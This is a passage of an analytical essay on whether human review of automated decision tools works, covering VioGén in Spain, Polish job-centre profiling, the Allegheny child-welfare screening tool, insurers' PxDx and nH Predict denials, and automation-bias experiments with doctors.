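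Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, asked the ministry for its data but did not get it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) therefore relied on published research, judicial records of killings, and interviews. In the version it studied, a police officer filled in a form with 35 risk indicators, marking each as present or not. Earlier forms asked, for example, about death threats, weapons and extreme jealousy. The program added up the indicators' fixed weights and assigned the woman one of five risk levels, which were "unappreciated", low, medium, high and extreme.

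At the lowest risk levels, police check on the woman discreetly from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The level also sets the deadline for the next assessment, which was 60 days for low risk, 30 days for medium, seven days for high and 72 hours for extreme.

The designers chose the cut-offs between levels partly to match the number of women in each level to the resources available for protecting them. A "low" rating therefore depends on police resources as well as on the woman's own risk. Eticas goes further, claiming that the system gives out only as many "extreme" ratings as the police have the resources to handle. This seems too strong, since the ministry says that the cut-offs do not change while the system is running.

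Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. Eticas mentions no formal penalty for raising it, but a higher level meant more work. Moving a woman from low to medium risk halved the time until her next assessment, and moving her to high risk meant reassessing her within a week. Only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers who monitored cases specialised in gender violence, so many officers had little training in when to raise a score.

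In 2022 police in Madrid asked Lobna Hemid the VioGén questions, and the system rated her at low risk. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband was held overnight and released the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death, as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports. One case can't show how often officers should have raised a rating, but it shows that a woman can be killed after officers accept a rating that is too low.

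### Where the 95% comes from

*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas's web summary of its audit, presents the 95% as one of the audit's most concerning findings. Eticas did not measure the figure itself but took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch also traces it to a study from that year. It therefore describes officers more than a decade ago, who were using an older form. The audit also says at one point that 95% of officers left the score alone, which differs from saying that 95% of scores were left alone, because a small group of officers could have made all the changes. The web summary also wrongly says that 35% of the women interviewed knew their risk score, whereas the audit says that 35% had not been told it.

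Even if the figure is right, an override rate can't show how many women VioGén rated too low, because it leaves out the errors that officers missed. It also can't show how many women VioGén rated too high, because officers could not lower a rating.

Some of the agreement has a fairly innocent explanation, which is that the officer who receives the score also filled in the form. If she thinks a man is dangerous, she can mark his jealousy as extreme before any score appears. Her judgement then affects the result without being recorded as an override.

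If the officer misunderstands an answer, the score reflects her misunderstanding, so comparing it with her own impression of the case won't reveal the error. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had gone through the process, and over 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Many women answer it just after an attack, while still in shock, and one interviewee had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Others found the questions ambiguous. Eticas found the women through a network of survivors and says its results do not generalise, but officers can misunderstand answers whatever the exact percentage.

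Time pressure probably made officers more likely to accept the automatic result. Eticas cites 2020 research observing that they relied on it more when the pandemic increased their workload.

### Does VioGén miss the women in most danger?

Eticas also examined the cases of 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 by a partner or former partner they had reported. 71 of them (56%) had no protection order. Eticas counts these 71 cases as false negatives, meaning cases of real danger that the system missed. However, it concedes that its data reflect the whole system, including the judge's decision, and not just the algorithm. The sample contains only women who died, so it can't show how many others the police protected.

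*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) is more favourable. Martínez Garay coordinated a University of Valencia team that finished its assessment in late 2022. The team found that VioGén identifies low risk well, since the vast majority of women with that rating suffer no later attack. It identifies high risk less well, because many women rated high or extreme also suffer no later attack. Police protection probably explains part of this. The designers also accepted many false alarms to miss fewer women in danger.

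Martínez Garay and her team urge caution about blaming VioGén for killings it did not predict, because such killings are so rare that any method of predicting them will produce a great many false alarms. This is a good reason not to treat each death as proof that the program failed. It is a weaker defence of the officer's role, because the officer is there to notice things about one woman that a statistical method can't.

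The team is not worried about false alarms as long as only the police use the ratings, since protecting a woman restricts the accused man very little. They would object if judges automatically imposed restrictions on men because of a high rating. They found no sign that judges generally do this, but think it could become more common.

### VioGén since 2024

The ministry replaced the system with VioGén-2 in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025), and a new protocol took effect at the end of June 2025. It states that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the score, and may change the result when she has information that justifies it. The Interior Ministry says that the system uses no machine learning.

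The protocol abolishes the "unappreciated" level, partly because some women rated at that level later suffered serious attacks. It tells officers to check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and documents, and to answer "don't know" as rarely as possible. These instructions may well do more good than reminding officers that the decision is theirs, because they give officers information they would otherwise lack.

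Madrid's regional government has asked for a review of the new system because three of the last four women killed in the region had low-risk ratings. But in 2021, about 87% of active cases were in the two lowest levels. If the share is similar now that the lowest level has gone, we would expect three or four out of four women killed to have had low ratings even if the score had no predictive value. If the police successfully protect women with higher ratings, the remaining deaths will also tend to be among women with low ratings. So we can't tell from these four deaths whether the score is useless or the protection works.

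Researchers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers VioGén. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) classifies it as likely to be high-risk, because police use it to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Martínez Garay and her colleagues think the current version falls outside the Act's definition of AI because it doesn't learn or adapt. If they are right, the Act's rules on human oversight don't apply to VioGén, even though its scores affect the safety of tens of thousands of women.

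### Poland's three profiles

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to give every unemployed person one of three profiles. The profile was supposed to reflect the person's "employment potential", as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska translate the term in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The program combined demographic information with answers from an interview that a member of staff conducted at a computer. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, each item earned between 0 and 8 points, and the final calculation determined the profile and which kinds of help the person could apply for.

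The questions sounded open but had fixed answers. When asking about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, the interviewer had to pick one of 22 replies. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of unemployed people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The third was the worst to be in. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed there, which reduced their chances of receiving help, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

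Formally, the clerk could change the profile. She met the person face to face and could hear about problems that none of the 22 answers described. But she had just entered those answers herself, and anyone who wanted to change the result would have had to explain why a calculation based on them was wrong. The person harmed by a bad profile had little power to make her reconsider. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, although many complained about the results through administrative law.

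A low rate of changes would be weak evidence that such profiles were right. If clerks changed one profile in 200, and those changes were all correct and caught every error, the program would have been right 99.5% of the time. That would be extraordinary for a points system that reduces someone's main obstacle to work to one of 22 answers. It is much more likely that clerks would leave many doubtful profiles unchanged.

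In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, but they kept using it. When an office keeps issuing profiles that it considers useless, a clerk's acceptance of one is weak evidence that she agrees with it.

Outsiders could not easily check the profiles either. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that restricted access to such algorithms often makes it unclear whether their statistical models were sound or used reliable data. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, studied the scheme using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It recommended giving people the right to appeal against their category.

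Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The government then decided to scrap profiling, and job centres stopped using it in 2019. The Commissioner's main objection would have applied even if clerks had reviewed every profile carefully.

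### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

Call screeners at Allegheny County's hotline decide which allegations of child abuse or neglect to send for investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score from 1 to 20. It draws on county records about everyone connected with the call, including their past contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioral health services. One model predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home, and another predicts whether somebody will call about the child again. The screener sees only the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case. The tool doesn't explain the score or show the data behind it.

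If a child's placement score is 18 or higher, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in". The screener can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves. For other calls, the screener can decide for or against an investigation, whatever the score, without anyone's approval.

After introducing the tool in August 2016, the county discovered that the database sometimes returned zeros for information the tool needed, so some screeners had seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared families with similar displayed scores but different correct ones. Screeners who followed the tool blindly would have sent both groups for investigation at the same rate.

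The researchers left out calls without a displayed score and calls where the screener had no choice, for example because the law requires an investigation of alleged sexual abuse. That left 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. The main results from the period after it were these:

| What the screener saw | What the correct score was | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|---|
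| "Mandatory" label | Any | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |

In the third and fourth rows, screeners who saw similar scores were about twice as likely to order an investigation when the true score was higher. They were much worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated families with exaggerated scores much like families with correct ones.

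The "mandatory" label allows a rough estimate of the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Screeners rejected 34% of all these labels and 43% of those the fault had produced, so they rejected fewer than 34% of those that matched the correct score. They were therefore better than chance at telling wrong labels from right ones, but they still sent 57% of the wrongly labelled families for investigation. Some of these families may have needed a visit anyway, since a placement score of 17 is not low and the call itself may have been alarming.

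A correct score in this study is only what the tool would have shown without the fault, and it might still be wrong about the child. The best evidence that screeners were right comes from what happened after the investigations. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. This check covers only families who received a visit, so it misses any children whom screeners wrongly left without one.

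The screeners did pay some attention to the tool. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after its introduction, probably because the county investigates as many as its resources allow, but the mix of calls they chose changed. Among families whose correct score would have carried the "mandatory" label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

Within that high-risk group, screeners ordered investigations at about the same rate whatever score the screen displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. The researchers infer from this that screeners recognised the danger from other information. But if the displayed score made no difference, it is odd that introducing the tool raised the investigation rate so much. There may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a modest effect.

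### What the screeners knew

The screeners knew what the caller had said, information the tool did not have. They could also open the county's records and see a family's correct history when the tool had received zeros instead. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the result. They also stress that the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

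This makes the fault unusually easy to catch. The right information was a few clicks away, and the program had failed to load it. If the records had been wrong, or if the model had overweighted something in them, the screeners would have had no correct version to compare with the score. The study is good evidence that people can correct a tool that is missing data, but much weaker evidence that they can correct one that weighs its data badly.

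The tool's reliance on public records has also raised concerns about fairness. A family that has asked the state for help appears more often in those records than one that has not, so its past requests could count against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined whether the tool had changed how screeners treated different groups. The rate of investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among families with the highest correct scores, the rate rose for both groups and did not appear to vary with neighbourhood poverty. The researchers concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor worsened the disparities they measured. This answers only part of the concern, because the score itself could be unfair even if screeners apply it evenly.

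### Which kinds of discretion were real

The clearest difference between the systems is that the Pittsburgh screeners had information that did not come through the score, and the score drew on records that the screeners had not entered. Comparing a screener's judgment with the score could therefore reveal a mistake in either. In Spain and Poland, officials supplied many or all of the answers that the program scored, so much of their agreement with the scores may just reflect their own input.

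The direction of the permitted changes matters too. A Spanish officer could only add to the police's workload, while a hotline screener could send one family for a visit and spare another. Screeners have to make such choices because the hotline can investigate only about 45% of calls. They needed a supervisor's approval to override "mandatory" labels, but they still overrode a third of them, perhaps because they could cite something in the call or the records.

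These cases don't prove that access to records or freedom to disagree caused the better result. The systems differ in country, task and staff, and nobody randomly assigned which screeners could see the records. The override rates are also not directly comparable. The Spanish figure covers all ratings and counts only increases, while the Pittsburgh figure covers only the highest-scoring families and counts only refusals to investigate. Spanish officers might have disagreed with extreme ratings just as often if the rules had allowed it.

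The Pittsburgh result may also be temporary. The study ended in December 2017, less than a year and a half after the tool came into use, when screeners could still draw on years of deciding without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired later would do as well. Bainbridge reported the same worry about later generations of plant operators.

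## Health insurance: medical review of automated claim denials

The screeners in Pittsburgh could open the records behind a score, which probably helped them catch errors in it. Doctors who review claims for American health insurers can usually open the patient's file too, but whether they do depends largely on how the insurer organises their work.

American health plans generally promise to pay for care that is medically necessary. Whether a blood test or another week of rehabilitation is necessary depends on the patient, and the insurer saves money each time it decides it is not. Many states therefore require one of the insurer's doctors, usually called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Regulators told the news organisation ProPublica that they expect this doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical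 expertise. Insurers can also promise this kind of review in their contracts. UnitedHealth, for example, told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

In a traditional review, staff enter a claim into the insurer's system, a nurse screens it and a medical director decides. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small bill was often cheaper than contesting it. The review therefore protected patients both because a doctor might notice that the care was justified and because the cost of her time discouraged the insurer from questioning small claims.

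### How PxDx works

Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people, found a way to avoid that cost with a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"). The system uses a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If the procedure on a bill matches the diagnosis, Cigna can pay automatically. If it doesn't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director.

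According to former employees, the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds. The patient then received a letter, signed by a doctor, saying the care was not medically necessary.

In a 2014 internal presentation, Cigna estimated that adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It was paying every claim for the test at the time. The estimated saving was roughly $135 per refusal, which would disappear if each one cost a few hundred dollars to process. The refusals were therefore profitable only if doctors reviewed the claims superficially.

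### What an average of 1.2 seconds means

ProPublica and its partner, The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal documents, and the article does not show how the average was calculated. An average like this is normally the total time divided by the number of cases, so a doctor who takes a minute to sign a batch of 50 claims averages 1.2 seconds per claim, even if she hasn't looked at any of them individually.

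An average of 1.2 seconds per denial left little time for careful review, even if the doctors spent much longer on some files than on others. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all 100 hours reading files for five minutes each and had signed the rest instantly, they would have read 1,200 files, or 0.4% of the total.

One director rejected 121,000 PxDx claims in January and February 2022, according to Cigna's monthly scorecards. If she had done nothing else for eight hours a day over about 40 working days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim, compared with 72 seconds for the imaginary clerk with 400 claims a day. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the scorecards counted denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

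### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and said it had used the process to help pay for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments". It also admitted using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

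PxDx compares codes with a list, which doesn't require AI, so calling it an AI system would be misleading. But the tool's simplicity is a poor excuse for doctors to sign denials quickly. It uses only the procedure and the diagnosis and leaves out almost everything else about the patient, so a doctor who opens the file has more to add than if the tool used more information.

Cigna also points out that these reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. This is true of the treatment in question, though the patient may still get an unexpected bill. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that the company also defends PxDx as an "industry-standard review" like those used by the federal agency that runs Medicare. ProPublica found, however, that the Medicare and Medicaid system automatically blocks payment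 of wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds.

The best argument for PxDx is that some refusals are routine. If a test is useless for a given illness, a doctor will reach the same answer in every file. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. He has a point about the clear cases, but an insurer that applies a fixed rule could publish it instead of sending letters that imply a doctor has considered the patient.

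Some cases are also less clear than they appear from their codes. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, even though the test had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a doctor, which presumably helped him to persist.

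### How a target took authority from naviHealth's staff

Staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, did look at individual patients, so the problem there was different. UnitedHealth renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's). The company manages care after a hospital stay, and many of its patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. These plans may pay for rehabilitation in a nursing home, but only while the patient needs it.

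Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The output includes a predicted discharge date and an assessment of the patient's mobility and cognitive capacity, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

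That series, by Ross and Herman of the health news site STAT, revealed that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days, and narrowed this to 1% in 2023. Managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. One former employee said naviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

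For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. STAT's summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes this as an "overall target", which suggests that the company measured it across many patients. A manager could then give one patient more time, but would have to give others less. For ten patients with predictions of 16.6 days, 1% of the combined 166 days is less than two days. A manager who wanted an extra week for one of them would have to cut a total of more than five days from the other nine.

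A target like this takes away authority even though the case manager can still recommend a longer stay and the medical director can still approve it. The manager faces consequences for disagreeing with the prediction, so she will probably save her objections for extreme cases. The director then sees mostly recommendations that match the tool's prediction and may mistake them for independent clinical opinions. When employees did argue that patients needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists.

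The target also makes the tool look more accurate than it is. If staff end patients' stays close to the predicted date, the company's records will show that patients left about when the tool predicted, whether or not they had recovered.

Ross and Herman describe how a medical reviewer could use a prediction as evidence of recovery. A medical director asserted that a patient named Walter had recovered enough to lose coverage, citing her predicted stay of 16.6 days, and naviHealth issued a payment denial two days later. But a forecast based on other patients can't show that Walter had recovered, which someone could determine only by examining her or reading her current notes.

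A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. He said that it helps patients and facilities plan for discharge, and that its predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". This may be accurate in the narrow sense that the software doesn't issue the denial, but it is much harder to accept as a description of how staff worked if they could lose their jobs for straying too far from the estimates. STAT's evidence from internal documents, patients' records and employees is strong evidence of pressure on staff, but it doesn't show how many patients lost coverage while they still needed care.

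### Where the lawsuits stand

No court has yet decided whether doctors at either company gave patients the review they were due. The plaintiffs in the main PxDx case, in California, allege that Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). Cigna denies this and says that several of the original plaintiffs' claims never went through PxDx.

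In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to payment. He let some of the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to Courthouse News, he said the idea that it is enough if "a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plain language of the plan. However, he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

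On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request, under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

The nH Predict case began in Minnesota in November 2023. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred several of the state-law claims but let the contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

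In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers UnitedHealth's internal AI review board. It does not require the company to produce the source code or the underlying data, because the judge was not persuaded that these mattered to a contract claim. This makes sense, since whether UnitedHealth kept its promise does not depend on how accurate the tool is.

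The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The company may have changed other policies at the same time, so this doesn't prove that the tool caused the increase. UnitedHealth disputes that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, calling the claim a "faulty premise", and the magistrate judge left that question for later. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

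### Do the new laws require good review?

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also review their tools' performance periodically and let regulators inspect the tools. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. An Arizona law passed the same year requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

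These laws require more than a doctor's presence. Signing 50 unopened files at once would be hard to defend under California's or Arizona's law. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many cases a doctor may handle, and it doesn't prohibit targets like naviHealth's. An insurer could have its doctors open every file for a few seconds and claim they had considered everything on the list.

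It is also unclear whether the older rules were too weak. California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble complying with the state's existing law. Yet Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade, and a former official said its lawyers had approved the idea. The public learned how fast the doctors worked because reporters obtained Cigna's records. Requiring insurers to give regulators such records routinely might achieve more than another rule about what doctors should consider.

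State laws also don't cover everyone, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage and largely exempts employers that pay their workers' claims themselves from state insurance rules. In 2024, the federal Medicare agency told insurers that a predicted length of stay can't on its own justify ending a patient's care. This guidance applies almost directly to nH Predict, but a reviewer could appear to comply by adding a sentence about the patient's progress to a decision already made on the basis of the prediction.

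### What reversals on appeal reveal

Without direct checks on quality, critics often cite how many denials insurers reverse on appeal. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage companies in June 2024. It found that the companies refused 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed refusals. For refusals issued by naviHealth, which processed half of the requests, the reversal rate was 97%. The figures cover requests to enter a facility, not decisions to end a stay, so they don't measure how well nH Predict works.

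Of every 100 refusals, 18 were appealed and about 17 of those were reversed. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore range from about 17%, if all 82 unappealed refusals were right, to about 99%, if all 82 were wrong. The true share is probably below 95%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, though some very sick patients with good cases may be unable to. A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was careless, since an appeal may include documents that she never saw. Even so, the inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been denied care they needed.

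The rates also vary by type of care. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that insurers reversed 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation facilities, and that investigators could not say how many of the original refusals were improper.

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their nH Predict denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. On those figures, of every 10,000 denials, 20 were appealed and 18 reversed. The other 9,980 were never tested on appeal, so the 90% is not an error rate for all denials, as posts on social media have claimed. The alleged appeal rate matches one that Rogin gave on PBS for insurers' denials in 2021, but it is far below the 18% that the inspector general found for nursing-facility admissions.

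Appeals are a poor substitute for careful review when few people file them. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so even if every appeal succeeded, 95 of every 100 denials would stand. Only an independent audit of a sample could show how many of the unappealed denials are wrong. The inspector general plans an in-depth review of sampled case files on care after hospital stays, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*.

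## Doctors who diagnose with AI

If human review works anywhere, it should work when radiologists read scans with the help of AI. They have years of training, finding disease is their job, and they look at the image themselves, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials without looking at the patients' files.

Medicine is also where researchers have tested expert reviewers most directly. In an experiment, the researchers know the right diagnosis and can decide when the AI will be wrong, so they can measure how often doctors catch its errors, which appeals against an insurer's decisions don't reveal.

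### Radiologists given wrong ratings

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. The researchers simulated a new AI product that suggested a rating for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed it was real. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

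*Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists corrected. Even the very experienced ones corrected fewer than half, and the inexperienced ones corrected one in five.

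Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. The right suggestions presumably helped them. If so, their unaided accuracy would have been below 80%, and wrong advice did less harm than the table implies. Accepting a rating one step too low also doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer. The error rate of 12 in 40 is probably much higher than a hospital would tolerate, which makes the setting artificial. But it also gave the radiologists many chances to become suspicious, and they still followed the suggestion most of the time.

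*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, once with AI annotations and once without. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

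This suggests that enough experience can protect a reader completely, which Dratsch and colleagues did not find. The evidence is weak, though, because each level of experience accounts for only 30 of these readings, probably from three radiologists who each read ten scans.

Doctors also make the opposite mistake and ignore an AI that is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Their misdiagnosis rate for the severe condition was 20.6% without AI and only slightly lower with it, even though the AI highlighted every severe case. Most of their errors involved patients with a low gradient, meaning the pressure difference across the valve was smaller than severe narrowing usually produces. The cardiologists may have trusted a familiar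 measurement over a program that contradicted it. A hospital therefore can't fix the problem just by telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI, because they would then reject more correct advice too.

### An AI that stopped working

Hospitals also rely on their doctors to notice when a tool that used to work well has stopped working, perhaps because of a software fault or a change in the patients. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

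The researchers recruited 48 German-speaking participants, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests, but had edited its answers so that nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as a further hint of a malfunction.

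Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others had to classify the recording first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Requiring an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes reviewers think for themselves, and the researchers expected it to help.

Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the fourth. Since every AI answer in the fourth block was wrong, 58% is also their catch rate there. That is higher than the catch rates in the mammogram experiment, but this task had only two possible answers, so guessing at random would have scored about 50%.

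Judging first did not help, as the two groups performed about equally well across the whole experiment. In the fourth block, those who judged first got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. But this gap is little more than one recording per person, and each group had only 24 people, so it is not enough to conclude that judging first does harm.

The initial answers of the participants who judged first showed how accurate they were alone, and this accuracy did not fall significantly from block to block. In the fourth block, the AI was always wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who switched to the AI's answer in that block replaced a correct classification of the sound with a wrong one.

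The participants' confidence in their own first answers fell earlier than their trust in the AI, which may help explain this behavior. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

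Human review lowered accuracy even while the AI was working well. In the first block the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They must have wrongly rejected between about 10% and 21% of its right answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful if the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the doctor alone. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than doctors working without it. A hospital that wants its doctors to act as a safety net should probably care more about the comparison with unaided doctors, because failing that test means patients would be better off without the AI.

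The experiment has limits. Participants had no patient to examine and almost no other clinical information, while a real doctor who doubted a heart sound could order an ultrasound. The AI went from good to useless within 40 recordings. Real faults are often subtler or come and go, which would make them harder to notice. Real doctors are also tired and short of time. The mismatched traces make the fourth block harder to interpret, though the steady accuracy of the first answers suggests that the traces didn't confuse people much.

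The researchers think hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect a failing system. This seems right, because someone who monitors a tool's output across thousands of patients can see that the share of abnormal results has suddenly dropped, while a doctor sees one patient at a time and has no baseline for comparison.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The participants who judged first could still classify heart sounds without the AI, even if they didn't always trust their answers. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice implies that doctors who use AI for long enough may lose the ability to diagnose without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for signs of this in four Polish clinics.

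In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients whose doctors have higher rates are better protected against cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors worked both with and without it.

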